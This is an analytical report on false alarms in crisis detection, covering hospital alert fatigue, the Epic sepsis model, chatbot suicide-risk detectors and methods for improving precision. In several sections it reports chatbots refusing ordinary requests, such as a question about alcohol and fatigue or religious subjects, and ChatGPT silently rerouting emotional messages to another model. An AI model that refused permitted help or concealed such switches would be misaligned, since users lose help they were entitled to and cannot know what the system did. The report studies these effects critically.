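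*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* contains a counterexample. The alerts warned clinicians that a patient's genes affect how the body processes certain painkillers. Between 2020 and 2024, the number of alerts rose from 232 to 612 a year, but the override rate stayed between 34% and 40%. Clinicians also seem to have been selective, overriding 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken such painkillers before and only about 4% of the others. This looks more like judgement than fatigue, although the judgement could still have been wrong.

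Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that gave a working definition of alert fatigue, which was based on the number of alerts. Ray and colleagues recommend measuring a large, lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. This measure is close to the second term of the formula for crises answered, and very few of the override studies measured anything like it.

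Sometimes the alert itself is faulty. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one meant to help nurses identify suicidal patients. It relied on diagnoses such as depression from the patient's general problem list instead of the diagnosis at admission, and it gave nurses no way to act from within the alert. Ignoring such an alert may be sensible, and retraining the nurses wouldn't fix it.

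### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known failure is a sepsis detector made by Epic, a medical records company, which hundreds of American hospitals adopted. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. When a patient who developed sepsis was compared with one who didn't, the model gave the patient with sepsis a higher score only 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. According to Hospital Pharmacy Europe, clinicians who followed the alerts would have had to evaluate 109 patients to find one case.

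Epic had reported much better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes to define sepsis, which he considered imprecise. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a later test in two county emergency departments, found that the tool also performed poorly there and that random alerts would have had similar specificity.

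Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits, with the threshold at each site set to catch 60% of cases:

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Specificity | Precision per visit | Alerts per case within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 83% | 13% | 35 |
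| Oregon | 6.4% | 88% | 26% | 26 |
| Emory | 3.5% | 94% | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 96% | 20% | 21 |

The new version was better than the old one at every site. At the same sensitivity, the old one's precision was between 7% and 14%. But staff would still get a lot of alerts, as the last column shows. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes, so a single patient can set it off many times. Another test, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a precision of 14.5% per hospital stay but about 4% per prediction, or roughly 24 false alerts for each true one. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for eight hours, which greatly reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

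None of these accuracy figures measures how often tired nurses ignored alerts for patients who really had sepsis. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* comes a little closer. An emergency department had introduced a rule-based alert that produced so many false positives that clinicians disengaged from it. For its replacement, the researchers chose a threshold intended to avoid alert fatigue, and accepted 76% sensitivity instead of their target of 80%. By the formula for crises answered, the lower sensitivity was worthwhile if the new threshold raised the response rate by about a twentieth, for example from 70% to 74%. An increase of that size seems plausible because clinicians had disengaged from the earlier alert, but this is a guess.

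### Are chat reviewers and parents like nurses?

Nurses and school officials get alerts in the middle of other work, much like the students in the 1995 experiment. A chat reviewer's whole job is to read flagged conversations, and she can usually check an alarm by reading what the user wrote. The experiments on checking suggest that she should be less inclined to dismiss flags just because earlier ones were false. But she is probably more exposed to monotony and long queues, so hospital override rates are a poor estimate of how often she would dismiss a real crisis.

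*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* recommends human review, partly to prevent alert fatigue. Review protects whoever receives the alerts afterwards, but the reviewers still have to read the false ones. Verily tested only the filter, so its results can't show how well reviewers would cope. Slingshot's psychologists couldn't keep up with the flags from the therapy chatbot Ash until the company tightened the threshold. This is evidence that they were overloaded, but not that their attention declined.

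A company could measure its reviewers' attention by copying the mammography experiment. Evans and colleagues suggested adding known cases to radiologists' normal work as a routine quality check. If a company added 100 realistic crisis conversations to the queue and reviewers acted on 90, their true response rate would probably be between 82% and 95%. Repeating the test at different times and workloads would show whether the rate falls. The company would have to remove the test cases before anyone alerted a real relative.

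Most parents and trusted contacts will never get an alert, and few will get enough to become tired of them. Human review also makes their alerts more reliable. In the earlier example, where reviewers dismissed 95% of false flags and passed on 90% of true ones, about 71% of the alerts that reached relatives were justified.

False alerts tend to cluster on the same users. The mother of a teenager who writes dark fiction might get three false alerts in a year and ignore the fourth. She can ask her child, but a frightened teenager may say that nothing is wrong, and after three false alerts the mother has less reason to doubt it.

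The wording of an alert might limit the harm done by false alarms. In one experiment, people played a game in which they could pay to avoid a possible loss. Flat recommendations to take precautions worked less well than probabilities, because the false certainty of the recommendations made them more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect. OpenAI's sample message to trusted contacts includes a warning that the system may have misread the conversation. This could help preserve trust after a false alarm, though it might also give a relative an excuse to do nothing.

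### What reaches the helplines

Helpline staff don't receive the detector's flags. A false flag adds to their work only if the user sees the banner and gets in touch, and the counsellor may not know that a chatbot prompted the call. For helplines, the danger is therefore more that staff will be overloaded than that they will start to doubt callers.

Even a low response to banners could create a lot of work. If 1% of the 12 million people falsely flagged in the ChatGPT example contacted a helpline, helplines would receive 120,000 contacts a week, enough to occupy 1,000 counsellors full time at 20 minutes per contact. The 260,000 correctly flagged people who might use a crisis service, based on the lower estimate from the Koko trial, would need about 2,200 more counsellors. These figures are illustrative and don't measure the demand that chatbots cause, and the contacts would be spread over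 many countries.

Some of the 120,000 contacts would be worth the counsellors' time, since someone who has shown no explicit sign of suicidal intent may still be lonely, frightened or worried about a friend. But if a helpline can't hire enough people, the extra contacts lengthen the wait for everyone, including callers in immediate danger who have never used a chatbot. The chatbot company may not notice this unless helplines ask callers how they found the number and report the answers.

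## How do false alarms change what users say and trust?

False alarms also affect the users who set them off. At 99% specificity, the detector in the ChatGPT example wrongly flags 12 million people a week. They may be irritated or feel watched, ignore later prompts, stop telling the chatbot when they are in distress, or move to another service. Many users have described being irritated. Hiding distress would do more damage, because the detector would then miss people, but the evidence that users do this is mostly indirect.

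### The backlash against rerouting

In September 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that it sometimes answered emotional messages with a different model from the one they had chosen. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded to the "strong reactions" in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. He said OpenAI was testing its safety router on sensitive and emotional topics. The router worked message by message, each switch was temporary, and ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked.

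According to The Decoder, ChatGPT didn't announce the switches, and one user's tests suggested that harmless emotional or personal messages often triggered them. Whether these were false alarms depends on what the router was meant to detect. OpenAI had first presented it as a safeguard for acute distress, but Turley's description covered any emotional topic.

OpenAI's later question-and-answer session on Reddit about a new model drew more than 1,200 comments, most of them sharply critical. Users complained that the router had reacted to venting about work, emotional remarks with no suicidal intent, and fictional violence in Dungeons & Dragons games. Some wanted paying customers to have the option of turning the router off. But The Decoder cautioned that the forum attracts unusually committed users, while most people who use ChatGPT don't know the differences between models.

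Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, counted complaints in 61,846 posts on X from a campaign to keep GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model that many users found warmer than its successors. A language model sorted the posts by content. Of the 57,419 that were clear enough to classify, 7.9% were mainly about routing, safety mechanisms or other changes to the model's behaviour, and 10% called on OpenAI to stop or undo such changes. Of the posts that called for this, 39% also argued that the alternatives to GPT-4o were inadequate, and 15% appealed to users' rights. These users seem to have objected more to the quality of the replies than to a violation of their rights.

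These percentages don't show how many wrongly flagged users minded. The posts came from 6,270 accounts that had all used the campaign's hashtag, and some of the changes they opposed were unrelated to distress. Wu also has not yet tested how reliably the language model assigned these two kinds of label.

OpenAI has acknowledged the downside of false alarms without quantifying it. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote that restrictions meant to protect mental health had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". He said the company would relax them in most cases. Rerouting is worse for a wrongly flagged user than a banner, because it changes the answer she gets.

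### Feeling watched or dismissed

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. They asked about all kinds of refusals, so not all of the examples began with a distress flag.

One man told a chatbot that alcohol made him more tired than it did when he was young. The chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and told him to see a doctor. He found this infantilising and began to wonder what the system would do with what he had told it. Another user felt ashamed when the chatbot refused to discuss something. She had come to prefer blunt refusals to gentle changes of subject because she could at least tell what had happened. By the same reasoning, an unannounced switch of model might damage trust more than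 a visible one.

The survey results were less negative than the interviews. On a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), users rated a set of example refusals 3.6 on average, and professionals 4.1. The two groups together rated the long-term effects (4.1) higher than the short-term effects (3.5). Most of the examples came from complaints in the news or on Reddit, which probably lowered the scores.

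Even a correct referral can feel like a dismissal. Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, surveyed 53 American adults who had used a chatbot during a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot had repeatedly told them to. One person became frustrated by the repeated advice and went to sleep instead. With only 53 people surveyed, the true rate of contacting a helpline could still be as high as about 6%, and higher among those who got a referral, because they were a smaller group.

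But 79% of respondents were satisfied with the conversation, and 60% later did something the researchers considered helpful. About 20% sought professional care, 18% talked to someone they knew, and 22% tried a coping technique the chatbot had suggested. The respondents had volunteered through a mental health charity, so people with worse experiences of chatbots may be missing.

Other papers argue that a bad response could put people off seeking help altogether. Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, suggest that a teenager opening up for the first time might take a stock helpline message as a rejection and not try again. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) warns that an abrupt refusal could leave someone in severe distress isolated. Both outcomes are plausible, but neither paper measured how often they happen.

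It is also unclear whether unneeded banners teach people to ignore later ones. Suppose a novelist sees 20 unneeded banners in a year, then sees another during a week when she is suicidal. A reviewer who had seen 20 false alarms out of 21 might stop believing them. The novelist already knows how she feels, but she might close the banner out of habit, without noticing that it offers a way to chat with someone.

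### What chatbots do when they notice risk

A wrongly flagged user may get the response designed for someone in danger. Two studies used simulated users to test how chatbots treat people who disclose a risk of suicide.

Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, tested OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. In the study, 43 therapists and trainees played fictional clients. In each conversation they disclosed seven risk factors for suicide, such as hopelessness, past self-harm or an earlier suicide attempt, with one in each message. They put these into their own words, then recorded what the model did in each of its 829 replies.

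Nearly all the replies expressed empathy and encouraged the client to seek support, but only 14% invited the client to keep talking about the problem. These invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. For a message about past self-harm, the estimated chance fell from about 5% at the start to 0.8% at the seventh message. Over the same messages, the model became more likely to acknowledge the risk explicitly, so a failure to detect the risk doesn't seem to explain the decline.

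The study can't show that the disclosures caused the withdrawal. Each message added one more risk factor, so the number of risks always rose with the length of the conversation. The model may invite less discussion as any conversation gets longer, and the therapists didn't hold any seven-message conversations about harmless subjects for comparison.

Newer chatbots behave differently. In September 2026, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 of them. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down the chatbot's suggestions of outside help up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history. Every chatbot recommended outside help at first, almost always in its first reply, but they diverged after the user declined. The table shows five of them:

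| Chatbot | Still urging help after 10 refusals | Raised it again after the change of subject | Replies to refusals that asked about safety | Replies to refusals that offered to keep talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99% | 99% | 2% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66% | 89% | 97% | 95% |
| ChatGPT default model | 0% | 34% | 98% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 1% | 84% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 76% | 100% | 100% |

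The first two columns are shares of conversations, and the last two are shares of replies. Except for the three that urged help most persistently, every chatbot offered to keep talking in at least 82% of its replies to refusals. OLMo's withdrawal is therefore not typical of current chatbots, although the script made offers to keep talking more likely, because the simulated user kept saying she would rather talk to the chatbot.

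Few of the chatbots tried to find out why the user had declined. Only 2% of the replies that urged outside help asked what was stopping her from getting it. In all five product lines with two versions, the newer version gave up sooner. Nepal and colleagues point out that nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be. The right level of persistence may also differ between someone in danger and someone flagged by mistake.

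Neither study included a false alarm, because the simulated users were all disclosing a risk of suicide. None of their scripted refusals was an explanation such as "I'm fine, this is for a story", so the studies don't show whether a chatbot would drop the subject after one or treat it as a denial. The chatbots raised outside help again less often after milder disclosures, in 40% of conversations that began with a passive wish to be dead compared with 68% of those that began with a stated intention. If false alarms mostly come from milder statements, wrongly flagged users may get fewer reminders than these simulated users did.

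### Why people hide suicidal thoughts

People hide suicidal thoughts from each other too, partly because they fear what the other person will do. A clinician in the study by Tang and colleagues said that when she has to escalate a client's suicidal intent, clients often feel that she has broken their trust, and some decide to tell her nothing in future so that she won't call the police again. She can try to repair the relationship over later sessions, but she doubted that a chatbot could do the same.

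Fear of the police or of hospitalisation also puts some people off crisis services, as the Koko trial and earlier research suggested. One user Tang and colleagues interviewed avoided 988, the American crisis line, because it had once checked her location.

Some people turn to chatbots to escape these worries. In the survey by Ajmani and colleagues, 33% of respondents had chosen a chatbot because they were afraid other people would judge them, and 26% because they didn't want to burden anyone. They may be telling the chatbot what they hide from other people. If they come to believe that it could alert someone, they have a reason to hide it from the chatbot too.

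None of this shows that a false flag from a chatbot causes concealment. The clinician's clients were suicidal, so better specificity would not have kept their trust. The fears people described were also about police, hospitals and other people's reactions, and a banner does not involve any of these. Concealment seems more likely when a flag can lead to an alert. For example, before ChatGPT notifies a user's trusted contact, it warns the user that it may do so. The warning is fairer than notifying the contact secretly, but it also shows users which kinds of statement to avoid.

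### How concealment would lower sensitivity

If false alarms do lead to concealment, even a modest effect could cancel the benefit of a more sensitive detector. The share of people in distress whom the detector finds would be

share found = sensitivity × (1 − share ever wrongly flagged × share of those who then hide distress)

Suppose a company is choosing between two thresholds. The higher one gives the usual 90% sensitivity and wrongly flags 1% of unaffected users each week. The lower one raises sensitivity to 95% but wrongly flags 3%. If errors are independent from week to week, the higher threshold wrongly flags 41% of unaffected users at least once in a year, and the lower one wrongly flags 80%.

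| Wrongly flagged users who later hide distress | Found with the higher threshold | Found with the lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 95% |
| 5% | 88% | 91% |
| 13% | 85% | 85% |
| 25% | 81% | 76% |

If more than about 13% of wrongly flagged users later hid their distress, the lower threshold would find fewer people. The true break-even point could be higher, because false flags cluster on the same users and users don't react to flags they don't see. It could also be lower, because people who have only heard about false alarms may become more guarded.

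The company might not notice if false alarms make users less open. Suppose 10% of the 1.8 million ChatGPT users who would have written explicitly about suicidal intent now keep it to themselves. The detector still flags 90% of those who write openly, or about 1.46 million people. Clinicians who read a random sample of conversations would find only the open cases, so they would still report a sensitivity of 90%. But the detector would flag only 81% of the original 1.8 million.

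The audit would also show the prevalence of suicidal intent falling from 0.15% to 0.135%, which could look like an improvement in users' mental health. OpenAI's October 2025 estimates have this weakness because they count signs of distress in what users write. A lower figure next year could mean fewer people were in distress or fewer were willing to tell ChatGPT.

If people started hinting instead of staying silent, a careful audit might notice. One respondent to the survey by Ajmani and colleagues asked how to tell whether "a 41 year old woman" had undiagnosed bipolar disorder, but was asking about their own condition. The respondent may not have been hiding anything, but a detector that looks for first-person statements could miss the message. Clinicians might recognise it from the rest of the conversation, and counting it as a miss would correctly lower the measured sensitivity.

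Users who leave for another service disappear from the audit. One person interviewed by Tang and colleagues switched to Gemini after ChatGPT refused requests on religious subjects. Switching to Gemini doesn't necessarily mean weaker protection, since two Gemini models were among the three most persistent in the test by Nepal and colleagues. Someone who runs an open-weight model on her own computer gives up more, because no banner appears and no reviewer or relative will hear about a crisis. The model would probably still suggest help at first, as all the open-weight models in that test did. How many people switch because of false alarms is unknown. Only 2.3% of the posts Wu classified from the campaign to keep GPT-4o were mainly about alternatives to it, but people who have already left have little reason to join that campaign.

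### The case for prompting people anyway

Some people are glad to be prompted to get help, even if only later. One man told Tang and colleagues that he had been angry and sad when ChatGPT urged him to get help, but now thought it had been right and wished he had listened sooner. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, which made the advice easier to follow. Kaveladze and colleagues, who criticise stock referrals, report that most people in the survey by Ajmani and colleagues wanted as much help as possible, including referrals, and were less concerned about possible harms. This suggests that users object more to a referral that replaces the conversation than to one that comes with it, though the two papers share several authors and so aren't independent.

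Research cited by Judd and colleagues found that asking about suicide in clinical settings doesn't cause suicidal thoughts and may reduce them. This is reassuring about chatbots that ask users whether they are safe, but the research concerns clinicians, who can listen to the answer and follow up. It is weaker evidence about banners, which don't ask anything, and no evidence about whether users keep trusting a system that repeatedly flags them by mistake.

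The threshold rule gives a rough estimate of how much concealment would matter for a banner. In the earlier illustration, a needed banner did 1,000 times as much good as an unneeded one did harm, which put the cut-off at 0.1%. Suppose that 1% of wrongly flagged users later have a crisis, and that 5% of those hide it because of the false flag and lose the benefit of a banner. The expected harm of an unneeded banner then rises by half, and the cut-off rises to 0.15%. Even if everyone in that 1% hid their crisis, the cut-off would be only about 1.1%, well below the 12% chance for a typical flagged user.

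So banners would be a bad idea only if hiding a crisis from the chatbot did users much more harm than missing one banner. It might, if they also lose supportive conversation, human review or an alert to someone who could have helped. But the calculation suggests that a company should worry more about unannounced rerouting and unneeded alerts, which give users stronger reasons to stop confiding, than about showing a discreet banner too often.

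### An experiment to measure lost trust

A chatbot company could measure these effects by randomly varying the banner threshold:

1. Select users whose scores fall just below the current threshold. Most of them will not be true cases, and none would normally get a banner.
2. Show the banner to a random half of them whenever their scores fall in this range, for six months. Everyone above the current threshold still gets it as usual.
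3. Run the same detector silently on both groups, and have clinicians read a sample of conversations from each, to see how many people later write about suicidal thoughts.
4. Compare how many people in each group contact a helpline, respond to later banners or stop using the chatbot.
5. Have outside researchers survey both groups anonymously about recent suicidal thoughts and whether they mentioned them to the chatbot.

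If the people who saw extra banners write less about suicide, they may be hiding their thoughts, or the banners may have helped them. The survey is essential for distinguishing between these explanations. If survey answers show that suicidal thoughts are equally common in both groups, but the people who saw extra banners tell the chatbot about them less often, concealment is the better explanation.

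The experiment would have to be large. If 2% of the users without extra banners later write about suicidal thoughts, the company would need about 73,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 1.8% among those who see them. That would be easy for ChatGPT, whose detector in the example raises nearly two million flags a day, but hard for a small therapy app. The survey would need many more invitations, because most people won't answer.

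A similar test could show whether secrecy makes rerouting worse. OpenAI could tell a random half of rerouted users about the switch and compare what the two groups disclose afterward.

Neither experiment would capture the effect of reputation. A user who reads on Reddit that ChatGPT reports people to the police may become guarded whichever group she is in. To measure that effect, a company would have to vary its policy between whole countries or school districts and separate the policy's effect from that of other differences between them.

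## What cuts false alarms without missing more crises?

Raising the threshold cuts false alarms but also misses more people in crisis. To reduce one kind of error without adding to the other, a company usually has to learn more about the users it flags.

### A second check on every flag

In two-stage screening, a classifier that needs little compute screens everyone. A slower verifier, usually a larger language model with written instructions, then checks only the cases it flags.

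Suppose a company screens a million ChatGPT users for a week, and 1,500 of them (0.15%) show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The classifier flags 95% of those 1,500 users and 1% of the others. The verifier then confirms 95% of the true flags and 2% of the false ones.

| | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the classifier | 1,425 | 9,985 | 12% |
| After the verifier | 1,354 | 200 | 87% |
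| After a verifier that shares the classifier's mistakes | 1,354 | 2,996 | 31% |

The verifier wrongly dismisses 71 people, which lowers sensitivity from 95% to 90%. A single detector with 90% sensitivity would need 99.98% specificity to do as well.

In the bottom row, both stages tend to misclassify the same text. If the classifier mistakes a novelist's chapter for a confession, the verifier may too, so the verifier lets through 30% of the false flags instead of 2%. A company that tested the verifier only on ordinary harmless messages could expect 87% precision and get 31%.

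Even then, the verifier saves a lot of work. With 1.2 billion users and five minutes per flag, reviewing everything the classifier flagged would take about 28,500 full-time staff. Reviewing only the flags the verifier passed on would take 3,900, or 10,900 if the two stages tended to make the same mistakes. The verifier adds little delay or computation, since it runs on only about 1% of users.

Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, tested a system of this kind with and without its verifier. The classifier was a small model tuned to miss as little as possible. The verifier was GPT-5-chat, instructed to dismiss metaphors, academic discussion and accounts of past events that showed no current risk.

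| Test set | System | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's safety messages | Classifier alone | 88.8% | 90.0% |
| | With the verifier | 87.7% | 98.4% |
| Reddit posts about mental health | Classifier alone | 89.0% | 92.5% |
| | With the verifier | 88.1% | 94.1% |

The verifier kept about 99% of the true flags on both test sets, but it dismissed 84% of the false flags on NVIDIA's messages and only 21% of those on the Reddit posts. In the example above, precision would be 47% if the verifier performed as it did on NVIDIA's messages and 15% if it performed as it did on the Reddit posts. Sensitivity would be about 94% in either case. Nine of the ten authors work for Sword Health, the company that built the system.

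The detector at the online clinic Cerebral, which combined a keyword filter with a model, is still the best evidence that a two-stage system can keep both false alarms and missed crises low in live use.

A verifier that only checks a classifier's flags can't recover anyone the classifier missed. The therapy chatbot Ash uses a classifier tuned for high recall, followed by a language model that checks the classifier's flags, yet psychologists confirmed 80 cases that this system had missed. *Beyond Simulations* doesn't report which stage missed them.

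Other evaluations give too little information to judge both missed crises and false alarms. In *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media*, a small classifier handled clear posts and several language models voted on the rest. This raised the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, from 94.7% to almost 100% on a dataset of implicit suicidal thoughts. On Reddit posts, which were mostly explicit, F1 fell from 97.2% to 96.6%. F1 alone doesn't show which type of error changed.

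*Copewell* (2026), which describes a mental wellness system made up of several AI agents, reports that the system flagged 30 of 30 crisis cases. It also reports that the system tends to flag harmless exaggeration, but doesn't give a rate. Sensitivity alone doesn't show how well the system avoids false alarms, since a detector that flagged everything would also catch all 30 cases.

### Reading the whole conversation

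A verifier that rereads the same message is likely to repeat the classifier's mistakes, but the rest of the conversation may correct them. Earlier messages can show whether "I'm doing it tonight" refers to resigning from a job or to suicide, which can prevent a false alarm or reveal a crisis that the message alone would not. For example, a system could recognize the Ash user's private code for suicidal thoughts only if it had read the explanation.

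Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026), in *MindGuard*, trained small classifiers to judge each message in the context of the conversation so far. For the test, ten psychologists played patients in conversations with a chatbot, and three others labelled 1,134 of the messages. A risk of self-harm or harm to others appeared in 3.7% of the messages, but 25.4% of the 67 conversations contained at least one such message.

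At settings that caught most of the risky messages, the classifiers raised far fewer false alarms than general-purpose safety models. Context may explain only part of this, because the researchers also trained the classifiers on mental health dialogues. The test set contains only about 42 risky messages, so missing one more would lower sensitivity by over two percentage points.

Areias and colleagues, who share several authors with that study, tested their full system on 400 simulated conversations that psychologists had labelled:

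| Unit | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Message | 57% | 96% |
| Conversation | 92% | 85% |

Judged by conversation, the system misses far fewer cases but raises more false alarms, because each conversation gives it several chances to do either.

The conversation-level false alarms were all about harm to other people. For self-harm, the system caught 91% of cases and had no false positives. But the test included at most 400 conversations, so the true false positive rate could still be 0.75% or higher. At that rate, only about 15% of its flags among ChatGPT's users would be correct.

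Performance didn't clearly decline in longer conversations, but only 47 conversations had 19 or more turns, and the researchers left out any that reached 50. Sophie Rottenberg's exchanges with ChatGPT ran to nearly 1,800 pages. *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer by the non-profit Partnership on AI, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both described difficulty keeping safeguards working over long conversations.

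Waiting for context can also delay a response. On average, the system first flagged a risk 1.9 turns later than the psychologists did. The median delay was zero, so a minority of conversations accounted for most of the delay.

The more history a detector uses, the more it intrudes on users' privacy. According to the Partnership on AI primer, past self-harm and suicide attempts are the most reliable signs of future risk, but most AI systems have no access to that history. A company could get some of it by searching a user's old conversations, but it would then have to keep very sensitive disclosures for longer, and a user who mentioned an old attempt once might be flagged more readily for years.

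### Running the same judge several times

Language models can give different answers to the same question because their output is partly random. Running a judge several times and requiring agreement removes some of this randomness.

Suppose that on each run a judge has a 5% chance of flagging a harmless conversation and a 90% chance of flagging a true case. If the company runs it four times and requires at least three flags, and the errors are independent, the false positive rate falls to about 0.05% and sensitivity rises to 95%. It is unusual for a change to improve both.

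The result is much worse for ambiguous cases. A judge that flags a hinted crisis only half the time has a 31% chance of flagging it in at least three runs out of four. Repeating the runs also doesn't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

*From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* gives an example of a consistent mistake. A language model judged whether chatbot replies followed safety rules that two clinicians had settled. With randomness switched off, it gave identical answers in three runs, but it flagged 55 of the 65 replies that already contained a crisis resource as still needing one. When the researchers asked the same model only whether those 55 replies contained a resource, it answered yes for 54.

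With randomness switched on, 30 of 294 conversations had outcomes that varied across three runs, so voting could have changed the result for only about one in ten.

The researchers' own system avoided this mistake by using ordinary software to search each reply for the numbers 988 and 911. But it still raised more false alarms than the judge when checking whether a crisis resource was missing (39 in 81, compared with 23 in 81), and both missed 2 of 13 true violations. So replacing a judge with explicit rules can remove a known error without making the system more accurate overall.

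In the Ash audit's September sample, requiring three flags out of four instead of one would have cut the conversations flagged for review by 55%, from 576 to 258. All three cases in which Ash had failed to offer crisis resources would still have been flagged. This doesn't establish the method's sensitivity, because the audit's random sample was too small to measure it precisely.

Four runs take about four times as much computing as one, which matters more for live screening than for an occasional audit. Farinhas and colleagues avoided most of the extra computing by using repeated judging only to label their training data, then training a small classifier on the majority labels. The classifier runs only once per message, but it may also learn any mistake the judge makes consistently.

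### Asking the user

A clarifying question can produce evidence that isn't in the conversation yet. In the million-user example, the classifier flagged 11,410 people. Suppose the chatbot asks each of them whether they are thinking about suicide. If 80% of the true cases say yes, and 5% of the others give an answer that looks like a yes, the company is left with 1,140 true cases and 499 false alarms, a precision of 70%.

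The other 285 true cases answer "no" or don't respond. If the company treats either as proof of safety, it misses all 285 crises. About 2.9% of the people who answer "no" or don't respond are true cases, nearly 20 times the share among all users. Under the illustrative ratios used earlier for the threshold rule, that is high enough to justify a banner and even a human review. A "no" may be a good reason not to alert a relative, but the company should keep showing the helpline number.

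This caution about denials is warranted because people have reasons to hide distress, and some flagged users in the Koko trial may have said they were not in crisis when they were.

The Partnership on AI primer describes a similar approach in QPR (question, persuade, refer), a crisis training method that teaches ordinary people to ask someone directly about suicide before guiding them to help. One person consulted for the primer wondered whether chatbots could play the same role.

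In the scoring guide that Bentley and colleagues used to rate chatbots, best practice is to ask at least one clear, direct question when there are signs of risk. Repeated or unnecessary questions count as a minor fault, while failing to ask, or wording the question so that it invites a "no", counts as potentially very harmful. This fits the small burden of an unneeded question, although the burden may be larger for a user who has to answer one every day.

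The closest test of the idea comes from Areias and colleagues. Once their verifier had confirmed a risk, the chatbot received instructions for its reply, including to seek clarification before escalating if the signal was ambiguous. Psychologists who didn't know which version they were reading then rated the responses:

| Chatbot | Appropriate response, without the system | With it | Excessive response, without the system | With it |
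|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 63% | 89% | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28% | 88% | 6.5% | 8.1% |

Most of the improvement came from fewer responses that were too weak. The small increases in excessive responses could be due to chance.

But the system also included a detector and several other instructions, so nobody can tell how much the clarifying questions contributed, or what their rates of false alarms and missed crises are on their own. The psychologists rated responses only when they had seen a risk in the conversation, so the results don't show how the chatbots treated people flagged by mistake.

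Asking a question first delays the response by at least one message, and the user may leave without answering. When someone appears to be in immediate danger, the chatbot can ask the question and give the helpline number in the same reply.

### Sending doubtful cases to people

Human reviewers could check the 1,554 flags that the better verifier passed on. If they confirm 90% of the true flags and dismiss 95% of the false ones, 1,218 true and 10 false flags remain. Precision rises from 87% to 99%, but sensitivity falls from 90% to 81%. The reviewers prevent false alerts for 190 people, but they also dismiss the flags of 136 people who are suicidal.

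Those reviewer error rates are assumptions. No large chatbot company appears to have published either one for its own staff. Human review also takes longer than automated checks and reduces every reviewed user's privacy, so companies may prefer to reserve it for cases that software can't settle.

That works only if there aren't too many doubtful cases. The rule-based system in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* had to establish facts about each conversation, and often it couldn't. The researchers compared three ways of handling the unknowns on 500 borderline prompts, taken from a benchmark that measures unnecessary refusals:

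| Treatment of unknown facts | Result |
|---|---|
| Assume the worst | 80 replies blocked |
| Assume there is no problem | 24 replies blocked |
| Ask a person | 431 conversations sent for review |

Sending 86% of conversations to reviewers would defeat the purpose of automatic screening. The prompts were unusually difficult, so the share should be much lower in ordinary traffic. The test measured how many conversations go to reviewers when the system assumes the worst, but not how many crises it misses. The researchers had no evidence on whether this approach catches crises that the other options would miss.

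Revising the system's definition of a crisis raised specificity from 27.6% to 60.5% on 94 messages labelled by clinicians, but lowered sensitivity from 94.4% to 83.3%. That meant 25 fewer false alarms and two more missed crises. The change might be an improvement if an alert triggers a police visit, but it would be worse overall if an alert displays a banner.

### Matching the response to the evidence

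The checks above lose some true cases at every step, but those people needn't lose all help. A company can show the banner as soon as the classifier raises a flag, call in reviewers only if the verifier agrees, and alert a relative only if the reviewers agree too:

| Response | People in crisis who get it | Others who get it | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banner, after the classifier | 1,425 | 9,985 | 12% |
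| Human review, after the verifier | 1,354 | 200 | 87% |
| Alert, after human review | 1,218 | 10 | 99% |

The 207 people in crisis whom the verifier or the reviewers wrongly dismiss still see the banner, but that may not be enough for someone who needed a phone call from a relative. Each step also adds delay, so the people who get the strongest response wait longest for it.

Grading depends on telling moderate risk from severe risk, which has been difficult for chatbots. The RAND study described in the Partnership on AI primer found that chatbots responded fairly consistently to the lowest-risk and highest-risk questions, but much less consistently to those in between. A company with three response levels may therefore replace some false alarms with responses that are merely too strong or too weak.

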